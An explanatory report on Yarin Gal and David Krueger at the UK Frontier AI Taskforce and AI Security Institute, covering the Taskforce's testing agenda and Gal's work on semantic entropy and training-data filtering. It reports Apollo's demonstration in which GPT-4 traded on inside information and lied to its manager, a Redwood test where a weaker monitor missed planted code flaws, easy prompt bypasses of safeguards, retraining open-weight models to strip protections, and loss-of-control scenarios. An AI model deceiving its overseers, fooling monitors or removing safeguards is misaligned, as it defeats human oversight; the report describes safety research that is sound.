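# Yarin Gal and David Krueger at the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

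## How Gal and Krueger came to the Taskforce

The machine-learning researchers Yarin Gal and David Krueger joined the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, Gal from the University of Oxford and Krueger from Cambridge. Ministers had set up the small team that year, and it soon took on measuring how dangerous the most capable AI models were. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 (AISI under both names). Gal stayed for years and works on safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Krueger left within months and now campaigns for a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing more powerful models.

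The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In 2023 that mostly meant large language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These models raise several separate concerns. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Gradual disempowerment happens more slowly, as companies, governments and individuals hand decisions to AI until people have little influence left.

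Safety testing, or evaluation, uses experiments to measure whether a model can do dangerous things and whether its protections hold. Pre-deployment testing is safety testing done before the developer releases the model. Protections are hardest to keep in place on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and retrain them to remove the protections.

### The Taskforce and its change of purpose

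Ministers first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update of the UK's security and foreign policy strategy, under the name Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is an AI system trained on massive amounts of data that people can use for many different tasks.) On 24 April they gave it an initial £100 million. Most of their promises in the announcement, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, concerned growth, and they treated safety mainly as a condition of public trust. The team would secure "sovereign" national capabilities, spread the use of AI through the economy, and spend its money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

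By June the emphasis had moved towards safety. On 18 June ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair. He was an investor and entrepreneur who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. Because Hogarth had money in the industry, he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. Ministers wanted the team to work like the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, which had been free to make decisions quickly, and Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

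In every other respect the Taskforce was an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's top civil servant answered for its spending, and DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for it. DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that only one of them was a frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join the department in April.

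Eleven weeks later Hogarth put the team's collective experience at more than 50 years. A few senior recruits can multiply that figure, and he gave no headcount beside it. His choice of measure does show that he was short of people whose research reputation could attract others, and he was competing for them with companies that paid far more. In the same report he renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce and narrowed its mission considerably, to evaluating risk from the most advanced models. The April version of the Taskforce, with its pilots and procurement, would have had little obvious use for Gal or Krueger.

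### Yarin Gal

Gal became known for his work on Bayesian deep learning. An ordinary neural network makes predictions from one fixed set of trained parameters, whereas a Bayesian one uses a range of parameter settings, each weighted by how plausible it is given the training data. The differences between the predictions from those settings measure how uncertain the network's answer is and help people decide whether to rely on it.

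Gal leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) and teaches computer science at Christ Church. MIT Technology Review put him on its European list of innovators under 35 in 2019 for his Bayesian work, according to the college's notice of his appointment, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. Hogarth explained the choice by calling Gal "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning". Gal had also spent years working out when a model's output deserves trust, which made him a sensible person to put in charge of testing models, though Hogarth did not make that argument.

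### David Krueger and the Statement on AI Risk

Krueger entered the field because he was afraid of where it was going. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had discovered deep learning in 2012 through Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures. He concluded that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades and went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. He had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry about human extinction. By his account, almost nobody was thinking about the question, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

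By 2023 Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge with a research group on deep learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from his Cambridge years, describes him as supervising seven PhD students, letting them direct their own research, and having no single alignment agenda.

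Two papers from 2022 give an idea of what Krueger worked on. Both are listed in *David Krueger*, a biography from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that later gave him a chair. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Krueger and colleagues studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but have learned the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because going to the end had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

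The other paper, by Skalse, Krueger and colleagues, is about the stand-in measures that designers use to train systems because they usually cannot write down what they really want. It calls a stand-in safe from gaming if no change in behaviour that raises the stand-in score can lower the true score. If the system can choose from every possible way of behaving, including random ones, this condition holds only when either the stand-in or the true measure gives every outcome the same value.

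Krueger did not think research of this kind would be enough. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from the same period, he described AI as a problem of global coordination in which technical work was "unlikely to play a decisive" part. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023), his comment piece for New Scientist, began with the White House press secretary trying not to laugh at a question about AI killing everyone. He thought the worry was reasonable and asked why more experts were not voicing it. The piece is dated 20 April, four days before ministers announced the £100 million.

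On 30 May, many experts declared in the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names on the first day.

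Krueger signed the statement and told the Canadian committee that he had initiated it. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the statement and collected the signatures, but did not credit anyone with the idea in its press release, so this report relies on Krueger's account.

Gal's name is not among the hundreds displayed on the web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. (Danit Gal, who is listed, is a different person.) The page does not display every signatory at once, so he may have signed later. Even if he didn't, that would tell us little about his opinions, since people decline to sign open letters for many reasons. Hogarth had signed, and so had two people he put on the Taskforce's advisory board in September, Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Several of Gal's machine-learning colleagues at Oxford also signed, including Michael Osborne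 and Philip Torr.

### The terms of September 2023

Hogarth announced both academics in the progress report of 7 September. Gal would "join as Research Director", with no end date, and keep his post as associate professor at Oxford. Krueger had no title and would be "working with the Taskforce as it scopes its research programme" for the eight weeks left before the summit.

Hogarth chaired the Taskforce, and Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had come from the Prime Minister's private office, directed it. Everyone the Taskforce appointed was subject to DSIT's rules on conflicts of interest and to the civil service rules that limit which jobs people may take when they leave.

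### What was Krueger's job?

Sources disagree about Krueger's role. Journalists at the time took the announcement literally. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described Krueger's role as "consultative" and Gal as the first research director. Krueger's own CV and his CIFAR biography give his title as Research Director, and the Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger* calls him "a research director" at the institute.

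The dates given for Krueger's job do not match either. His CV lists it as September to December 2023, at most four months. In *AI Safety Institute*, the organisation's third progress report, dated 5 February, Hogarth (2024) thanked him for "a brilliant six months" of help in setting it up and said that he was returning to academia and advocacy. Mattila also writes that he left in early 2024 after six months, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an introduction to an interview with Krueger.

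The dates are easier to explain. Six months before 5 February is early August, and Hogarth was already recruiting in July, so Krueger may well have been helping for some weeks before anyone announced it. His formal engagement could then have ended in December, with the public thanks following in the next progress report. The organisation's announcements were not a reliable guide to when people worked there. Hogarth announced Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher from Google DeepMind, in February 2024, but Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he joined in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024.

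Krueger's title of Research Director is harder to confirm. The best evidence against it is a paragraph of the February report about two people who were moving on, Rumman Chowdhury and Krueger. Hogarth recalled that he had announced Chowdhury as a Research Director, but he called Krueger only "Assistant Professor". If Krueger had held the same rank, that would have been the natural place to mention it.

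Krueger's title appears in three places, but all three probably trace back to him, because people usually supply their own biographies. Still, progress reports are publicity and aren't reliable as staff lists. The Taskforce was a few months old and growing fast, so Krueger may have received the title after 7 September, or used it internally without any announcement.

Krueger helped to plan the Taskforce's research in the autumn of 2023, and by 5 February 2024 he had left or was about to leave. Hogarth gave him no title in the first or third report. Only a contract or a DSIT personnel record could settle whether he formally held the post of Research Director, and Hogarth's wording does not show that Krueger's description of his job is false. "Former Research Director" is best treated as Krueger's own account of the role.

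### From Taskforce to AISI

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Nine AI companies agreed there that governments could test their next models before and after release. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body with a larger mission. By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing. It had 23 technical researchers and planned to have 50 or 60 by the end of the year.

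Its research leadership changed quickly in those months. Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, was announced as a Research Director in October 2023. By 5 February 2024 she and Hogarth had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", and that day Hogarth named Irving and Christopher Summerfield as new Research Directors alongside Gal. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposal to keep very capable AI systems honest by having them argue against each other before a human judge. Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, took charge of research on AI's effects on society.

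Rajkumar, the only researcher in June 2023, left the civil service in August 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) credited him as one of the institute's founders. The organisation became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note at the top of Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. Irving became Chief Scientist and has since announced that he is leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research.

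The government departments that deal with the institute have also changed. In September 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the minister for AI, addressing it to the Cabinet Office and a new business department. Ministers have also launched another AI Taskforce, in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Lord Vallance chairs this taskforce, which deals with the government's overall AI strategy and is separate from the one Gal and Krueger joined.

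## What the Taskforce set out to study

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that an AI model approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and that progress in modelling biology could add to biosecurity threats. He thought the government should test models for such abilities because companies would be "marking their own homework" unless "a neutral third party" developed the tests.

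Ministers gave fuller reasons in November 2023, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Companies ran most tests of the leading models themselves, without any common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required national security knowledge that only governments had. The UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI also contained an economic argument. An AI company, like one that emits carbon, does not pay the full cost of the harm it causes, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that doesn't.

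The government's testers would be free of commercial pressure, but they depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. They could not block a release, and they did not intend to declare any model "safe". In an early account of its work, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that no one could use them to manipulate the results, and that it planned to publish only some of its findings. Secrecy makes sense for tests that involve weapons, but it meant the public would have to take many of the government's results on trust, much as it had with the companies' own results.

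### Access, computers and partners

In June 2023, several large AI companies promised the Taskforce early access to their models. In September, Hogarth described this as a commitment they had already made. On 30 October, he wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report that the team was still working with the companies to secure access. When he reported in February that pre-deployment testing had begun, he did not name the models or the companies.

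The team also needed computing power, because researchers in universities and government had far less of it than those in industry. At first it worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street. For larger experiments, it helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of the processors used to train and run AI models. Hogarth wanted the extra power partly for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Bristol had not yet built the machine when the summit took place, so the team produced its first results without it.

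Outside organisations did much of the early work. Hogarth named six in September, and there were 11 by the end of October and more than 20 by February. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, was to assess risks just beyond those of existing models. It specialised in testing whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, studied cyberattacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, led its work. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce its two co-founders to design tests of social effects. Apollo Research, which joined in October, studied whether models might deceive the people in charge of them.

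### The demonstrations at Bletchley

For the first day of the summit, Hogarth planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These covered more risks than the summit itself, which the UK government had decided to focus on misuse and loss of control. The AI Safety Institute later said it had wanted to show policymakers and others the state of the field, and had not meant to present robust research.

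On misuse, it published the research it had done before the summit without saying which parts it had shown there. Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and getting stolen data out, and compared a language model's performance on each with an expert's. The conclusion, based on experts' judgement, was that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. Nobody had measured how novices managed without a model, so the study could not show how much difference the model made. In other tests, models and web searches mostly gave people similar information. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which a search engine could not do, but they were wrong so often that they might also set a novice back.

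The team, working with the company Faculty AI, used basic prompting to bypass a model's safeguards immediately and get its help with a dual-use task (one with both peaceful and harmful applications). More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and did not need much skill. In-house researchers also tested models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period.

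For the demonstration on societal harm, the team invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model, in the role of a friend, to recommend careers. If a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, 93% of the model's suggestions were to become a diplomat and only 4% to become a historian. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% for diplomat and 74% for historian. The team also repeated an earlier study of image generators. Newer generators made better pictures, but the stereotypes remained, and some generators still drew mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person".

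Three partners supplied the material on loss of control. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tested an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, by telling it to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one run the agent researched the student accurately and drafted an email but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Redwood Research had a strong model write code with deliberate security flaws and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time, which is a bad sign for plans to use trusted but less capable models as supervisors.

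The BBC reported Apollo's demonstration in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo set up GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a trader for a fictional company, told it that the company was in trouble, and gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal, but it bought the shares 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that his team had to search for a scenario that produced this behaviour, which he described as "more of an accident" than a strategy. The experiment showed that a model could deceive its users without being instructed to, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use, because Apollo had built the pressure into the scenario.

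AISI named the session's subject, unpredictable progress, but gave no other details. The microbiology scores would have suited the session, but the team may have used something else.

### The discussion paper

The UK government published the discussion paper on 25 October, a week before the summit. The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed intelligence assessments among the paper's sources, and Hogarth later wrote that the paper included previously classified information. The government did not present the paper as policy.

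The paper groups risks under three main headings. Societal harms include false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. Misuse covers cyberattacks, disinformation, and biological or chemical weapons. The third is loss of control over AI, and the UK government described two ways it might happen.

People might hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until the economy depends on it so heavily that taking control back becomes very costly. This could happen without any developer intending it, and people may struggle to stop it even if they see it happening. Researchers now call a similar idea gradual disempowerment.

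Alternatively, AI systems might act to increase their own influence, which would probably be easier if people had already handed over a lot of control. A system would need a disposition to reduce human control and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals that its developers never intended. Useful abilities would include manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, and copying itself. A catastrophe would also require AI to control something consequential, such as military or financial systems, whether people granted that control or the AI seized it.

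The government called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Many experts thought it very unlikely, and some complained that it distracted from harms already happening. Other researchers thought that AI systems would act against human control by default if development continued on its current path. Without taking a side, the government concluded that the risks needed more research however likely they were. This conclusion suited a government setting up a research team, but it was reasonable given how much the experts disagreed.

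It described safety testing as "ad-hoc", without established standards or scientific grounding. Testers cannot try every possible input, and users often discovered abilities that testers had missed before release. Better prompts, new tools or a little extra training could also cheaply give a model new abilities after testing. The day after the paper came out, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, whose first job would be this kind of testing.

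### From the paper to the tests

The government listed the Taskforce's subjects of study four times between October and February, in slightly different words. The November list comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's plan for the institute.

| Discussion paper, October | Summit demonstrations, November | Plan for the institute, November | Testing areas, February |
|---|---|---|---|
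| Misuse | Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse |
| Societal harms | Societal harm | Societal impacts | Societal impacts |
| Loss of control | Loss of human control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems |
| Weak safeguards, as a factor in other risks | No separate session | System safety and security | Safeguards |
| Unexpected new abilities | Unpredictable progress | No separate area | No separate area |

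The headings changed little, but some of the work under them became narrower. In November, misuse still included large-scale disinformation; by February the team was concentrating on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Safeguards, by contrast, grew from a general worry in the discussion paper into a testing area of their own. This may be partly because the team had broken them easily, though AISI did not give that as a reason.

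AISI narrowed the work on loss of control as well as dropping the name. In February it planned to test whether AI systems could copy themselves, persuade or deceive people, and create more capable AI. A system would need abilities like these to take control, but tests for them cannot show whether people are giving control away. The work on societal impacts came closest to studying this, since AISI wanted to know what tasks people were using AI for at home and at work. A practical reason for the gap was that testers can examine a model in a laboratory but not an economy's dependence on AI. AISI acknowledged that its first agenda left out some risks, and it hoped to work on more of them in time.

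### Who shaped the programme?

The clearest individual credits go to people other than Gal and Krueger. Khlaaf led the cybersecurity partnership, Chowdhury joined to develop the work on safety infrastructure and social effects, and Summerfield took over the work on societal impacts in February.

Krueger's CV lists him as a co-writer of the discussion paper and an organiser of the summit. The government thanked a panel of eight reviewers in the paper, including Bengio and Christiano, but did not credit any authors in its acknowledgements, so the absence of Krueger's name is weak evidence that he didn't co-write it. The paper's concern with goals that developers did not intend matches his research, but many alignment researchers shared that concern by 2023.

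In a University of Cambridge interview dated 1 November 2023, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, Krueger called himself a research director in the Taskforce and said that the team was developing "technical infrastructure to support governance", including ways of evaluating AI systems. He did not name a project of his own. He repeated the line about companies marking their own homework, and his description of the team's purpose was very close to the one Hogarth had published two days earlier. This suggests that he knew the programme well, but anyone on the team could have picked up those phrases.

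He was more specific about the limits of testing. He warned that new ways of prompting a model might bring out dangerous abilities or get past its protections, and that its behaviour might be unpredictable once someone had retrained it or combined it with other tools. The same warnings appear in the discussion paper, which fits his claim to have helped write it, although he could also have learned of these problems from colleagues or the research literature. At this stage he was still asking for better tests, and he only later argued that testing gives false assurance.

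There is less evidence about Gal. Hogarth did not link him to a particular project in any of the three progress reports, and did not mention him in the second. When his college, Christ Church, Oxford, announced his new job, it presented Hogarth's case for testing as the mission for "Yarin and his new team", but that announcement is not good evidence that Gal devised the programme.

The best lead on Gal's possible influence is the work on safeguards. In a later, undated job advert, AISI named Gal and Irving as advisers to the team that attacks and evaluates safeguards. The team's leader, Xander Davies, is one of Gal's PhD students, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In February 2024, however, Hogarth was still advertising for team leaders in cybersecurity and safeguards. Gal may have pushed for safeguards to become one of the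 four testing areas, or he may have joined the work after others had chosen it.

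## Yarin Gal's research and his approach to AI risk

Gal has written little about how dangerous he thinks AI is, and he does not seem to have signed an open letter or given a long interview about it. His fullest public statement is a blog post from March 2024, which deals with how to test AI systems rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

Most of his approach to risk therefore has to be inferred from his research. He seems to want researchers to find where a model fails, measure the failure, and build protections that other people can try to break. This approach is attractive because researchers can follow it without first settling whether AI could wipe out humanity. A hospital or a government can use a good measurement now, and somebody can demonstrate that a protection is weak, whereas predictions about superintelligence are much harder to check.

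### Testing against an opponent

Gal (2024) began *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* with Volkswagen, whose cars cut their emissions during laboratory tests. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. He thought AI testers had the same problem, because a developer wants a good score and may find a way to get one without making the system safer.

He had seen this happen in a public competition he and his colleagues ran for AI systems that mark tumours on brain scans and show where they are unsure. If the organisers had penalised only false alarms, a system could have won by never reporting a tumour. They closed that loophole and several others, but entrants then found more. Some raised their scores by exploiting a numerical flaw in the scoring formula.

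Testing for misuse is harder still, because the testers also have to come up with the attacks. Gal gave the example of a cooking assistant that is asked how to get chips out of a deep fryer and how to get a cake out of an oven. If the user adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant might recommend using fingers for the chips, so one of the two answers is dangerous. If the user says there are no gloves either, both answers might be dangerous, which would double the measured risk even though the model is the same. Someone else could always think of a worse prompt, so a test like this gives only a lower bound on the true risk.

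Testers can also exaggerate how well an attack works if they tune it on the same questions they use for the final score. Gal wanted them to keep the final questions separate. He also wanted one person to design the measure and another to attack the model, since their incentives conflict.

Gal warned that a badly designed test creates "a false sense of security", but he saw this as a reason to build better tests. The lower bound is still awkward for any government tester, because a good result cannot establish that a model is safe. AISI had already decided not to declare models safe, though Gal wrote that his post was not about AISI.

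Gal discussed only people who misuse a model. He used the Volkswagen story to make a point about the carmaker's incentives, though it could also illustrate a common worry about loss of control, that an AI system might behave well because it has detected a test.

### Semantic entropy

In June 2024, Gal and three colleagues published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in Nature (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a method for catching some of the false statements that language models make. People call almost any such statement a "hallucination", but the researchers concentrated on wrong answers that depend on chance, which they called confabulations. When they asked a model which protein the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a different one, even with identical instructions.

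Semantic entropy helps detect this by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. A measure based on wording can make a model look unsure when it isn't, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question. A second language model then compared the answers and grouped together those that implied each other. Finally, they calculated the entropy of the groups:

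−Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. When a model's probabilities were available, the researchers used them to weight the answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine share a meaning and one differs, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer can set an entropy threshold above which the system warns the user or declines to answer.

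This method doesn't require the right answer or examples of past mistakes. Like Gal's earlier work on Bayesian neural networks, it treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but here all the answers come from one fixed set of parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and mathematical word problems. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

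| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy based on wording | 0.691 |
| A detector trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

This is a clear improvement, but a score of 0.79 still means the method gets about one pair in five the wrong way round. Some mistakes came from the grouping. For example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched.

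The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 fairly obscure people and broke the biographies down into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim might answer, put them to the model, and compared the new answers with the original claim. Semantic entropy beat two simpler checks overall, though one of them did slightly better once the system was refusing to answer more than about a fifth of the questions.

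The method cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten answers will agree and the entropy will be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. The method also cannot catch a model that misleads people systematically. If the trading model in Apollo's demonstration had told its manager the same lie every time, semantic entropy would not have flagged it. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that AI is most dangerous when it does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

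Gal told the University of Oxford that answers from language models are cheap but "reliability is the biggest bottleneck", and that the extra computing is worthwhile where reliability matters.

Medicine was one of the first fields where researchers followed this up. In a 2025 study listed on his profile page at OATML, his research group, Gal and several doctors and researchers tested semantic entropy on questions from a UK exam in obstetrics and gynaecology. It identified uncertain answers better than perplexity, a standard measure based on the probability of the words. The clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends the method as ready to use as a safety check in clinical work, but this is not evidence that hospitals have adopted it.

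Gal's group has since adapted the idea to check individual steps of mathematical reasoning. In June 2026, OATML listed another paper by Gal and others on making long answers more reliable by rejecting hallucinations. Other researchers are still proposing new measures of uncertainty about meaning, for example in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026).

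The scores from 2024 may not carry over to current models. The largest model in the main comparison had 70 billion parameters and is now long out of date. Farquhar and colleagues also noticed that asking the model whether its answer was true worked better as models grew, so that method may now work as well as theirs.

### Deep Ignorance

Semantic entropy is meant for honest users who want reliable answers. Gal has also worked on protecting open-weight models from people who try to get harmful answers from them. He called this "a remaining massive challenge" in Christ Church's *Open-source AI safety* in August 2025.

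Developers usually add safeguards at the end, by training a finished model to refuse harmful requests or by disrupting the way it processes harmful text. The harmful knowledge tends to remain in the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can make that knowledge usable again with at most a few hundred steps of further training (a step is one small update to the model's parameters), and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

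O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether it helps to keep hazardous material out of a model's training data. The team came from Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, an AI research group. They used a language model to list keywords from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to biological threats, then flagged any training document containing at least two of those keywords, about 8% of the total. The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept the ones that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

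They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test had the kind of loophole Gal had warned about, because always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. The team made harder versions of the test, and on one where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

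The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on text about those subjects. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times more than the safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Filtering also survived this ordinary retraining, which matters because companies often retrain open-weight models for innocent reasons.

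O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but warned that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. In the last phase of training, the classifier in the milder filter cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so the stricter filter must have deleted a lot of harmless biology. Christ Church therefore overstated the method's precision when it wrote that it removed "only the relevant materials".

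The biggest weakness is that a filtered model can still use harmful information that somebody gives it. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the missing subjects. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers pointed out that a person who can find such a passage may not need much help from the model. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so if the model can combine many documents or explain them to a novice.

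The amount of retraining is also less impressive in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and an attacker with those resources could probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues thought that good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might take even more expertise. They left open how much of this material an attacker would need, and whether filtering would work as well on larger and more capable models.

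Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made their models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model needs specific documents to learn precise scientific facts, but can become rude or compliant without them. If they are right, filtering could make some kinds of misuse harder but would do little about a model that tends to resist human control.

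Gal deserves limited credit for the project. He, Irving and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI all gave it "extensive advising", and Biderman had the original idea. The project is still good evidence of the kind of protection Gal supports.

He and Krueger also co-wrote *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) with 17 others. Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model that already has it. They argued that it could not be a complete solution, because the same knowledge can be useful or harmful and because a model may combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose. Combining harmless facts is a problem for filtering too. The two men evidently agreed about some of the limits of technical safeguards, though not necessarily about what should follow from them.

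### From Research Director to adviser

Gal's exact position at AISI is hard to trace after 2024. In May of that year, Hogarth named Gal, Irving and Summerfield as the three Research Directors in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). An undated staff page, the AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal*, still gave him that title after the organisation changed its name in February 2025. By July 2026, his OATML profile described him as "Expert Advisor to AISI". In November 2026, the AI Security Institute named Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind, as its Research Directors and did not include Gal among its leaders.

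The change probably came between February 2025 and July 2026, or earlier if the staff page was out of date. Neither Gal nor AISI appears to have explained it publicly. It may have affected Gal's work less than the titles suggest, since he kept his Oxford post throughout and wrote as early as March 2024 that he had helped to "create and advise" the Taskforce. He described working with several teams on their research questions and test procedures, which might explain why Hogarth never linked him to any one project.

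According to his profile at OATML, his own group, Gal "founded the Safeguards team" while he was at the Taskforce. Hogarth was still looking for someone to lead that team in February 2024, but Gal could easily have started the work before it had a permanent leader. The profile makes it more likely that he helped turn safeguards into one of AISI's four testing areas.

### The SOFAIR Lab

Gal's newest project, the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, focuses on building open models. It is one of two national labs that will share £60 million of public research money, according to the University of Edinburgh. University College London leads it, with Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh as partners. UKRI, the public body that funds it, has set aside £2 million for each lab to train at least ten doctoral students.

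In July 2026, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* named Gal among the lab's leading academic partners but did not describe his particular role. The lab wants to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware and is better than current systems at reasoning, explaining itself and recognising its own uncertainty. Gal has worked on the last of these for most of his career. The researchers also plan to build their own open-source frontier model as a testbed.

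A capable model that runs on ordinary computers would be useful to people who cannot afford a data centre, and it would make AI less dependent on a few large companies. It would also be very hard to monitor and impossible to recall. *Deep Ignorance* was meant to reduce this problem by filtering training data. The lab will be able to do this, unlike most users of open models, because the data must be filtered before training begins. The University of Oxford did not mention filtering or any other protection against misuse in its announcement, so it is not clear whether the lab will filter its data.

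## David Krueger's departure, his criticism of safety testing and his call for a halt

In two interviews with Mattila, which the magazine Merion West published in July 2026, Krueger gave two main reasons for leaving the institute. He could not continue his public outreach while he worked for the government, and he thought the team's work was inadequate to the risk. Most of that work was technical research and safety testing, which he said "provides false assurances and is predictably going to break down and fail".

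In February 2024, Hogarth wrote only that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. This fits the first reason and leaves out the second, as one would expect from a public thank-you. In November 2023, Krueger was still asking for better tests. He gave his reasons for leaving more than two years later, while running a campaign against the development of superintelligence, so he may have remembered his objections as firmer than they were.

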